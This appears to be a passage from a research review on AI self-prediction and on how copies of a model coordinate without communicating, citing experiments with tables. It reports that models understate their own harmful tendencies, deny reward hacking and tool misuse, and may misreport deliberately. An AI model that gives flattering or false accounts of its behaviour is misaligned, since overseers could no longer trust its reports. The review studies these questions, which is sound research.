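If the simulation has to fit into one forward pass, it should work best for the start of an answer. The network computes probabilities for the next word directly, but the third word depends on the first two, so the model would have to settle those internally first. The accuracies of the trained models follow this pattern:

| Property predicted | First | Second | Third |
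|---|---|---|---|
| Word, GPT-4o | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Word, Llama 70B | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% |
| Letter, GPT-4o | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| Letter, Llama 70B | 63.7% | 47.7% | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls far more steeply across successive words than across successive letters. GPT-4o predicted the third word no better than a constant guess would. The difference makes sense if the model is simulating the first word of its answer, which usually contains the first three letters.

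The limit of a single pass would explain the failure with film reviews. It would also explain why most models could not predict the length of a text or the name of the main character in a story.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides some independent evidence for such a limit. It describes using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary text. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and by eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. The network might still hold information about later text in a form these probes cannot read.

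These results are consistent with self-simulation, but they don't rule out other explanations. The third word of an answer is harder to predict than earlier words by any method, including explicit modelling, because small differences at the start lead to different continuations.

In Naphade and colleagues' ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of where long reasoning would lead it were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choices were. So models can sometimes predict the outcome of a long process. This complicates the view that a model predicts itself by running itself, because GPT-5.2 can hardly have run through pages of reasoning in a single pass. It may have relied on a general belief about where reflection tends to lead, for example that reflection makes it more cautious. The comparison does not show whether it did, because the predictions were compared only with the model's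 own quick choices, not with an outsider's predictions.

### Giving way to pushback

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict whether they would change their first answer if the user responded "Are you sure?" Most models did no better than if they had always given the same prediction.

To simulate this behaviour, the model would have to compute its first answer, add the user's challenge, compute a second answer and compare the two, all before producing a word. An explicit modeller could skip these steps if it had learned which kinds of question make assistants change their answers when challenged, but most of these models apparently had not learned this well enough to beat the constant guess.

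### Newer models and general tendencies

In their replication, Blandfort and Pawar gave four newer models the same kind of training, with 30,000 questions about properties of their own answers, and tested them on categories held back from training. All four improved (see the earlier table), with Llama-3.3-70B rising from 45.8% to 73.6%. This confirms that models can learn to predict properties of their single answers, even in categories they weren't trained on. But the figures don't show whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider would, because they include no second model trained on the same answers.

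Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same trained models about their general tendencies. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In one version the model saw only a description of the situation, and in the other it saw the exact test questions. The table gives the average correlation before and after training:

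| Model | Description only | Exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Llama's accuracy on single answers rose by nearly 28 points, but how well it predicted its own tendencies hardly changed. Among the other models, correlations with the exact questions changed noticeably only for Gemma and DeepSeek, and both fell.

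Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis that fits the two-step mechanism well. They suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its network already contains information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to the question about the answer. No single pass through the network contains a tendency, such as how often the model gives way across 100 exam questions. To find that rate by simulation, the model would have to simulate 100 conversations and count the results. Training can teach it the rate as a separate fact, but a rate learned for one kind of question is of little use for another.

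They suggest testing this by showing a model all the questions in a category and asking for the overall rate, then asking about each question separately and averaging the predictions. Both methods give the model the same information, but the second should work better if the model's difficulty is in adding up many simulations.

Self-simulation has much less support as an explanation of how models predict their general tendencies. In their wider study of nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' accounts of their own tendencies mostly describe AI assistants in general. Binder and colleagues found a different limit, in that their training did not improve how well copies of a model coordinated with each other.

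### Looking inside the network

Two experiments by Naphade and colleagues give evidence about how self-prediction works internally. In the first, they fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be a label drawn at random from a list of 50. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, a type of question that had not appeared in training. The model learned to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, it could not have predicted them from a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

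This is a good quirk test, as the debate about people uses the term, because no description the model could have read mentioned the quirk. But a model can predict its first word by ignoring the part of the question about prediction and answering the original question. Binder and colleagues asked about properties such as the second letter to prevent this shortcut. The random labels are therefore better evidence about the first step of the proposed mechanism than about the second.

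In the other experiment, Qwen3-32B responded to ethical dilemmas by either choosing a side at once or predicting which side it would take after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues measured which side the network favoured at each layer and found that the two cases separated at layer 60. At that layer, the network's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier part of the text, was more spread out when the model was predicting. Copying the attention pattern from the prediction run into the immediate-choice run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two.

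The prediction request therefore changes the computation in a way that affects the outcome, but this does not show that the model carries out the two steps. In this task, the model predicts the choice itself, so there is no further property for a second step to extract. The change in attention might reflect a simulation of later reasoning, or just a broader reading of the dilemma.

The Fuji example allows a more direct test. If the model computes "Fuji" on the way to "u", researchers should be able to find a representation of "Fuji" in the middle layers while the model answers the question about the second letter. They could then replace it with a representation of another mountain and check whether the predicted letter changes to that mountain's second letter. The replacement is necessary because the network might compute "Fuji" as a by-product and get the letter in some other way.

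On the related question of tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar propose a probe to check whether a model's internal activity as it answers contains information about its own rates that the model leaves out of its reports. They studied only behaviour and left the probe for later work.

### Simulation without introspection

Binder and colleagues call the ability they found introspection, which they define by its results. Roughly, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it can report the fact while a stronger model with the same training data cannot. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this leaves out something essential to introspection in the strong sense, namely a representation of one's own states. Applied to the Fuji example, their argument runs as follows:

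1. The model computes "Fuji" using its own weights. An outsider cannot recover this from the prompt alone, so the model has privileged access.
2. The model then extracts "u" from "Fuji". This is an ordinary operation on a word.
3. At neither step does the network need to represent the fact that "Fuji" is its own answer, or that it is in any particular state.
4. Self-simulation can therefore meet the condition of privileged access without any representation of the model's own states.

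Singh and colleagues argue that using internal states does not show that a network knows about them, since every computation in a language model uses internal states. When a model classifies a review as positive, its answer comes from its own internal activity, and nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. They compare this to computer programs, which all use values stored in memory, though only some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

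A commenter in the forum discussion makes a similar point about a much simpler system, linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A linear regression may match the predictions of another linear regression better than a different kind of statistical model does, but it would be odd to call it introspective for that reason. Lindsey reaches a related conclusion in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He attributes models' advantage in predicting themselves to the concepts they have learned, and doesn't see it as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

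Singh and colleagues acknowledge alternatives to the strong definition, including accounts like Evans's, on which people know their beliefs by thinking about the world. Self-simulation fits such accounts quite well, since the model answers the question about the mountain and treats the result as an answer to a question about itself. In the debate about people, this is closer to Gordon's version of simulation than to Goldman's, which includes a step where the person recognises their own state by introspection.

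Song and colleagues set a different and stricter standard. They require a model to report on itself more reliably than a third party could with any method that needs as little computation, including sampling the model's behaviour. Self-prediction is unlikely to meet this standard, because an outsider with access to the model can ask it the original question and look at the second letter of its answer. That may be a reason not to call self-prediction "introspection". This matters less for a copy that has to predict another copy without communicating, because it cannot observe the other's answer and may have no better guide than its own decision process.

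## The view that a model predicts itself from general knowledge of AI assistants

If models predict themselves by explicit modelling, asking about "AI agents in general" instead of "you" should not make their predictions less accurate, and a second model with the same information should predict the first as well as the first predicts itself. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson claimed that an onlooker could have given the same explanations as the shoppers they studied. The main evidence for this view concerns tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pressure.

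### Nine evaluations

In September 2026 Blandfort and Pawar reported a test of twelve model entries from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with written reasoning turned off and once with a little of it.

Some of their nine evaluations are short exchanges. In one, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, about people of different ages, races and sexes. In another, it answers an exam question correctly and the user then insists on a different answer. Others run for many steps, such as one in which a simulated airline customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids.

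Each evaluation measures the model's rate of some behavior under several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. A predictor estimates the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. It can therefore score well even if all its estimates are too low, as long as they are higher for conditions where the measured rate is higher. A predictor that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero.

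In the pushback evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would change its answer 0% of the time in every subject. Its real behaviour correlated at +0.37 with the average rate at which other models changed their answers. That average can be calculated without asking Llama anything.

Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings using one part of the data, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the remaining data once. Of their thirteen expectations, nine held exactly, one held in part, and three failed. The table shows the average correlations across models and evaluations.

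| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
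| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody: the average is the prediction | +0.53 |

### Changing who the question is about

Models given only a description can predict almost nothing about their own tendencies. Showing them the test items improves their predictions a good deal, but it helps just as much when the question is about AI agents in general. The difference between those two scores is −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any benefit from asking a model about itself is probably very small.

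One weakness of the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is that Sonnet might be better than the six smaller models at reading a record of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each smaller model read every model's record, including its own. The models scored +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on the others', so a model apparently gains nothing from having produced the record.

Averaging may explain part of the lead for other models' answers (+0.35), which looks like the most damaging result for self-knowledge. An average of several noisy answers is usually more accurate than a single answer. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If models simulated themselves, the first correlation should be clearly higher, at least where models behave differently.

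Whether they do behave differently varies by evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. It is only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. It reaches about 0.97 for breaches of the airline's policy. But in that evaluation the models saw only the opening of each conversation before predicting, and may have failed because long conversations are hard to foresee.

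The yes-or-no decisions are the better test because the model could see the whole question, the answer is one word, and about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Even so, models scored +0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about agents in general, and other models' averaged answers scored +0.29. Simulation may have been harder than it looks, because models had to predict the gap between approval rates for two groups of people, which is often only a few percentage points.

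### Could the models be simulating anyway?

The generic question is a flawed control because the description of the situation still says "you". A model might therefore simulate itself and report the result as a fact about assistants in general. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person. When shown the exact items, the six smaller models then scored +0.37 on questions about themselves and +0.38 on questions about a typical assistant.

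They take this to show that the generic answers do not depend on hidden self-simulation. But equal scores cannot rule it out, because the test items still addressed the model directly, and a model might run its own decision process on any item it reads, whatever the question is about. The stronger evidence against self-simulation is that the answers fit other models' behaviour nearly as well as the model's own.

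The first part of the data showed a sign of such a process. When models saw exam questions and predicted how a named rival would do on them, their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the rival's (+0.21). GPT-4o made the same kind of egocentric error about Llama in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that reading an item triggers the model's own processing of it, which then influences the prediction. On the held-out data, though, models' answers about exam accuracy fitted their own results only 0.03 better than other models' results, so the effect may be weak or due to chance.

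The written answers look more like explicit modelling. When asked about a typical assistant in one pushback case, a model reasoned that such assistants give great weight to a confident user, and predicted that all of them would give way. When asked about itself, the same model often just stated a policy of not giving way. When a model did give an intermediate figure for itself, its reasoning was already about "some instances of the AI". A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything behind its answer, but here it at least includes the kind of belief that explicit modelling requires.

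### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" does consistently make the answers more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of agents in general when working from a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher. This rules out the explanation that questions about "you" push every estimate towards zero.

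A more favourable answer can also be more accurate. In an evaluation of reward hacking, where the model can earn points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong, models working from a description overestimated the rate for agents in general by 31 percentage points but underestimated their own by only 2. Across all nine evaluations, however, answers about "you" understated the measured rates by 19 percentage points on average, while answers about agents in general understated them by 7.

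Models also deny bad behaviour more strongly when the question describes it more explicitly. One Gemini model, given a vague description of the reward-hacking test, estimated its own rate at 75% on average. When told that the behaviour was picking the wrong answer for points, it estimated 0%. Because a model might deliberately misreport its tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. The resulting estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and that they added the analysis of the shift after seeing the test results.

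A broader tendency of models to favour themselves may be involved. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that four widely used models strongly preferred themselves, across five studies with about 20,000 queries. The studies did not compare the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, so they can support the claim that a bias exists but cannot show how large it is in self-prediction.

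### Stronger models

The larger models showed little improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones. On the four evaluations where the comparison was possible, the correlation between models' description-based answers about themselves and their behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. When the models could see the items, the average correlations were +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones.

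Where the larger models improved at predicting themselves, they improved just as much at predicting others. Written reasoning made GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro more accurate when they could see the items, but it also made them more accurate about agents in general. Better reasoning seems to help a model understand the situation. Newer models have overtaken all three. Across the twelve entries, accuracy from a description rose with exam performance (r = +0.48), but with so few entries, a trend that size could easily be chance.

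### Where a generic picture would come from

Training supplies many texts about AI assistants, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither learning to continue text nor later training on people's preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. A model can therefore become very helpful without learning how often it backs down. People who give way in arguments can remember doing so, but a fresh copy of a model has no record of its past behaviour unless someone puts one in the context.

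This account explains why different models describe themselves similarly. On yes-or-no decisions, models' self-descriptions correlated at +0.74 with one another on average, but at only +0.35 with the models' own behaviour. In a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, every model gave the same denial in every condition.

Self-descriptions are not always so uniform. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models gave distinct personality profiles when describing themselves. For the nine models that people also rated, the self-ratings and human ratings were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it the most guarded of the nine. Models evidently do not all share exactly the same picture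 of an assistant. But a model's distinctive picture of itself can still be wrong, just as Anna could have a mistaken theory of her own character.

### Judgements about language

A model's probabilities for different sentences are a more exact target than a tendency, because researchers can read them directly from an open model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used them to test 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

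Their first experiment used pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair they calculated two quantities:

- the direct preference, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model assigns to a whole sentence
- the stated preference, which is how strongly the model favours the first sentence when asked a question such as which is better English, averaged over both orders of presentation

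They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. A higher correlation within a model than between models would not be enough to show special access. Suppose model A's stated preferences correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities and at 0.10 with model B's. That gap could arise only because A and B learned from different texts and so have different probabilities. The informative comparison is with a model whose probabilities are almost the same as A's.

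The OLMo family provides such models. Its developers trained several versions on the same data, changing only the random seed, which also changed the order of the data. Across six sets of test items, a model's stated preferences correlated almost exactly as strongly with its own probabilities as with those of the other OLMo models. The correlations averaged between 0.14 and 0.40, while the differences between them ranged from −0.011 to +0.008 and were not statistically significant.

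The same held across all 21 models. The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's stated preferences fitted the other's probabilities. Once Song and colleagues controlled for this similarity, a model's stated preferences fitted its own probabilities no better than another model's. Their second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text. Two of its four sets of texts consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words, so that knowing the right answer would not make all models look alike. The models showed no special access to their own probabilities on these sets either.

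The experiments have limited bearing on self-prediction. Only three of the eight questions about grammar asked which sentence the model would produce, and the main analysis averages over all eight. A model can therefore answer most of the questions well by recognising the ungrammatical sentence, even if it might write that sentence itself. The models also had no training in self-prediction. The experiments do show that a model's stated preferences and its probabilities can both be accurate while being only loosely connected. In the grammar experiment, no model's stated preferences correlated with its own probabilities above 0.25 on the pairs where models disagreed.

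### Guessing the temperature

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed that a model introspects if its report about an internal state is accurate and the state helped cause the report. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then used the sentence to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they slept. They can correctly say that they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading.

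In the first of two experiments, the researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

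The second experiment used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. It compared three judges: the model that had just written the sentence, and a separate run of that model and a different model, both shown the prompt and the sentence. None did better than chance, and the model that had just written the sentence did no better than the other two judges. The models apparently applied a general belief that high temperatures produce strange text.

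This is a clear example of explicit modelling, but only weak evidence against self-simulation. The software applies the sampling temperature after the network has run, so the network can infer it only from the words already chosen, which an outsider can also read. A model would therefore get no information about the temperature by running its own decision process.

### How far the replies go

A defender of self-simulation can point out that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about single answers, whereas these studies mostly used models without that training and asked about tendencies or linguistic knowledge. This is a good reply to the results based on descriptions, but it is less convincing for the +0.24 result, where Blandfort and Pawar showed models one test item at a time and averaged the answers. A model that could simulate its response to each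 item should have had an advantage in at least some of the simpler evaluations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd model behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two variables. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on data about itself or about the other, to predict whether such edits would change that model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. However, simulating an edit's effect would require a model to work out its response both with and without the edit, which may be more than it can do in a single pass.

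There is also some evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' predictions held any information beyond what could be learned from other models' measured behaviour. When the models could see the items, a partial correlation of +0.12 remained (95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly from the yes-or-no decisions and the pushback evaluation. This may reflect a small amount of self-knowledge, or equally a sensible reading of the items that would have predicted any assistant's behaviour but that the other models' average happened to miss.

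Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's own explanations help predict its answers slightly better than other models' explanations do. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why, and a second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient. Explanations removed about a third of the second model's avoidable errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the benefit fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. They infer that models have privileged self-knowledge. But every substitute came from a different family, so the benefit could have fallen because those models were less similar to the one being predicted. Substitutes from a near-identical model, like the OLMo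 versions, would have distinguished self-knowledge from similarity.

Fine-tuning studies are harder to explain if models predict themselves only from general knowledge of AI assistants. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different considerations, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of assistants. Models can therefore have specific information about their own tendencies, even if ordinary training seldom provides it in a form they can report.

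In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey weighs much of this literature and still holds that models predict themselves best, thanks to their own learned concepts. He prefers to call this ability self-modelling or self-simulation, and to keep the word "introspection" for access to a model's current internal states. As an example of the difference, he mentions that the mechanism a model uses to decide whether it knows of a person appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about that person, so the model can answer a question about its own knowledge without examining that knowledge.

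Lindsey's reading is compatible with the results of Song and colleagues. They deny that a model has an advantage beyond its similarity to itself, and he offers an explanation of why similarity helps. The weak results on tendencies refute neither position, because there was hardly any advantage to explain. The evidence favours general beliefs as the main source of what untrained models say about their tendencies, while simulation remains a good explanation of trained models' predictions of short answers.

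### Similarity and the exact copy

If a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself, that advantage is as useful as self-knowledge for predicting a copy. Suppose that how accurately A predicts B depends on how similarly they behave. In the same context, an exact copy is as similar to A as A is to itself, so A can predict the copy as well as it predicts itself.

Private access to its own current state would be less help to a model trying to predict a copy. In his main experiment, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This ability gives a model information about that particular run, but not about a copy that received no injection.

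An exact copy's advantage still depends on what it has to predict. On the short answers that Binder and colleagues studied, a trained model beat an outsider by more than ten percentage points. For tendencies, the corresponding advantage in Blandfort and Pawar's data was 0.02 in correlation. A copy predicting how often its twin will give way to a user would do better to rely on measurements of other models than on its own expectations. Its twin would probably share those expectations, so agreement between the two copies is no reason to trust their forecast.

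Models may also give flattering answers about their copies. In the test of tool misuse, models denied the behaviour for every model named in the question, including themselves, but gave varied and partly accurate answers about AI agents in general. If models treat a question about "another copy of you" like a question about a named model, asking about AI agents in general should give a better prediction of what the copy will do.

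## The view that copies match because they behave alike

Two copies that have to choose the same file name may not need to predict anything. If they have the same context, each can choose a name as it normally would, and they will often pick the same one. Default similarity is the simplest of the three explanations, so matching is evidence of prediction only if the copies match more often, or in a different way, than their habits alone would produce.

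### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the chance that two independent copies give the same answer to the same question. If a model gives its first possible answer with probability p₁, two copies both give it with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up all the possible answers gives

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

A model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% has an agreement rate of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Two copies of it will name the same animal 46% of the time, even though neither considers the other.

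For two different models, the formula multiplies the first model's probability for each answer by the second model's, then adds the results. If the first model answers "cat" 60% of the time, and the second answers "cat" 30% of the time and never "bear" or "bat", they agree only 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3).

In a matching game, both players win if they give the same answer. In a differing game, both win if they give different ones. The copies' chance of winning is A in the first game and 1 − A in the second. It depends on how they choose among the three animals:

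| How both copies choose | Win at matching | Win at differing |
|---|---|---|
| As they normally would | 46% | 54% |
| Always the most likely animal | 100% | 0% |
| Each animal with equal probability | 33% | 67% |

The middle row is an example of a general rule. Identical deterministic copies with identical input always win at matching and always lose at differing, because the same computation on the same input has only one result. This is true even if they reason at length about each other. If each copy works out that the other will say "cat" and switches to "bear" to avoid it, both say "bear". Prediction can't help such copies differ, and they would match without it, so perfect matching is no evidence that they predicted each other. The argument that identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice relies on the same rule.

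Random choice, by contrast, works better in differing games than in matching games. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who chooses uniformly among n options wins a matching game with probability 1/n and a differing game with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other player does, and that no other strategy guarantees more. With 100 cities to choose from, such a player wins a differing game 99% of the time.

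Their example of a differing game is hiring. Two firms use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each AI can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one AI studies CVs and the other studies cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both study the same type of document, they make the same mistakes and the figure is 69%.

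### Matching without trying

To separate habit from strategy, Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions to 16 models and 301 people under three conditions. In the first, the subject only had to give a valid answer. In the second, it would get a reward only if its answer matched another subject's, and in the third only if the answers differed. The people could win a dollar, while the models had only the instruction to go on. The table shows how often pairs gave the same answer:

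| Pair | No incentive | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Most of the agreement between copies occurs even without an incentive to match. Adding the incentive raises agreement by 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for pairs of different models and 17 for people, so it helps copies no more than the others. Copies agree more often than pairs of different models by 22 points without the incentive and 20 points with it. We would expect the incentive to widen this gap if models could predict their own copies especially well and used those predictions to match them.

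Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case. Its agreement rate was 0.92 with no incentive, 0.92 when matching was rewarded and 0.93 when differing was rewarded. It hardly ever changed its answer, so it succeeded at matching and failed at differing.

The comparison is flawed in one respect, because the prompts for the matching and differing games told the models to think thoroughly and the prompt without an incentive did not. Ballestero and colleagues added the instruction to that prompt for the 14 models still available. Agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement between different models fell from 35% to 26%. From this lower baseline, the incentive to match adds roughly 27 points for copies and 26 for different models. Habit therefore explains less of the matching than it first appeared to, but it still explains nearly all of the copies' lead over different models.

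### Schelling points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often match by choosing an option that stands out, called a Schelling point or focal point. For example, most people choose heads when they have to match a stranger on heads or tails.

The models also look for answers that stand out. When asked for a positive number with no incentive to match, they mostly said 7 or 42, and only 5.8% of their answers were 1. When they were rewarded for matching, 78.8% were 1. When they chose letters, the reward moved "e", the most common letter in English, from fifth most popular to half of all answers. Habit alone cannot explain these shifts, because copies that kept to their habits would have gone on saying 7 and 42.

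But choosing a focal point doesn't necessarily require predicting anyone. Ballestero and colleagues build on three ways of choosing that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished in 1994. A player can give the first answer that comes to mind, the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind, or the answer that stands out as a solution to the problem, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. Only the second clearly involves a prediction. A copy that looks for the number that stands out is answering for itself, and another copy with the same context will tend to give the same answer. This goes beyond default similarity, which covers only agreement when there is no reward for agreeing. But the copies still match because they behave alike, since they share a way of solving matching problems as well as a set of favourite answers.

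Looking for a focal point can also make copies match less often. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement rate fell from 89% with no incentive to 79% when matching was rewarded, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 showed smaller drops. Part of the fall may come from the instruction to think, which lowers agreement by itself. Still, a copy of Claude 4 Sonnet with accurate knowledge of its own habits could have matched its partner 89% of the time by answering as it would with no incentive.

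The question about athletes shows how this can happen. With no incentive, 68% of all the models' answers were LeBron James. With an incentive to match, his share fell to 37% and Lionel Messi's rose from 14% to 34%. Both men are sensible focal points, so the answers split between them. The chance that two answers drawn from the whole pool would agree, which is the sum of the squared shares, fell from about 0.49 to 0.29. The question about letters caused a similar split. Half of the models' answers were "e" and 46% were "a", whereas 73% of people chose "a".

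### Knowing that the partner is a copy

A model that predicts its copies should benefit from knowing that it is playing with one. In a supplementary experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told the models that the other player was a person using an identical copy of them. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Both changes are statistically significant improvements, but they are tiny compared with the effect of the incentives. Telling the models that they were playing with another person, with no mention of a copy, changed agreement by about one point.

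The models' written reasoning often mentioned the copy, so they had not ignored the information. Ballestero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify this reasoning. When the models were rewarded for matching a copy, they wrote much more about which option stood out and less about what would come to the other player's mind. Knowing that the partner was a copy ought to help most with self-simulation, but it made the models less likely to describe a prediction. When they were rewarded for differing, they wrote more about choosing at random.

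The models may still have been simulating their partners. The original prompt already described the other player as "another LLM", so if the models had been treating this partner as similar to themselves all along, learning that it was a copy would add little. But in that case the results give us no reason to prefer simulation to habit.

Training a model to predict itself does not seem to help it match its copies either. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a Schelling point task from OpenAI's evaluation suite before and after that training. Its score rose from −0.05 to 0, which they still consider low. If copies matched by predicting each other, better self-prediction should have helped. However, the training also brought little improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge, so GPT-4o may have failed to apply its new skill where it would have been useful.

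### Choosing from a list

A model can fall back on a favourite answer to an open question, but a list of options may not include that answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Subjects had to pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner. The main comparison pooled seven open models, so it mostly concerns related or merely similar models rather than exact copies.

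The models agreed more than people did when they were just picking answers. As in Ballestero's experiment, this advantage shrank when they had to guess or match each other's answers. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family also agreed substantially more than a mixed group did.

Aharon and colleagues varied how much GPT-oss-120B reasoned before it answered, and found that more reasoning did not improve its matching and sometimes made it worse. The model would often write an elaborate justification and then choose the first option in the list, although the researchers had shuffled the order. Choosing by position helps only copies with the same context. Two copies that chose the first option would match perfectly if they had the list in the same order, but only by luck if the list was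 shuffled separately for each.

Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above on both sets of questions, while asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. A shared belief can apparently produce matches where habit does not, though here the belief was about people, and the researchers had to prompt the models to use it.

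### The same model in two roles

The argument from behaving alike is at its strongest when both copies face the same question. It weakens when they have different jobs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who share all winnings and losses:

1. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob has to guess which, and cannot see it because of a wall.
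2. Alice can remove the wall at a cost of 5, turn a light on or leave it off for free, or end the game for a payoff of 1.
3. Bob then guesses, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 0.5.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. The light could earn the full 10, but only if Alice and Bob agree on what it means, and they have no chance to discuss it. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability r, using it is worth

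10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10.

This is more than 5 only if r is above 75%. With a stranger who finds both meanings equally natural, r is 50% and the light is worth nothing on average. The light might be worth using with a copy, because the meaning that seems natural to Alice may also seem natural to Bob.

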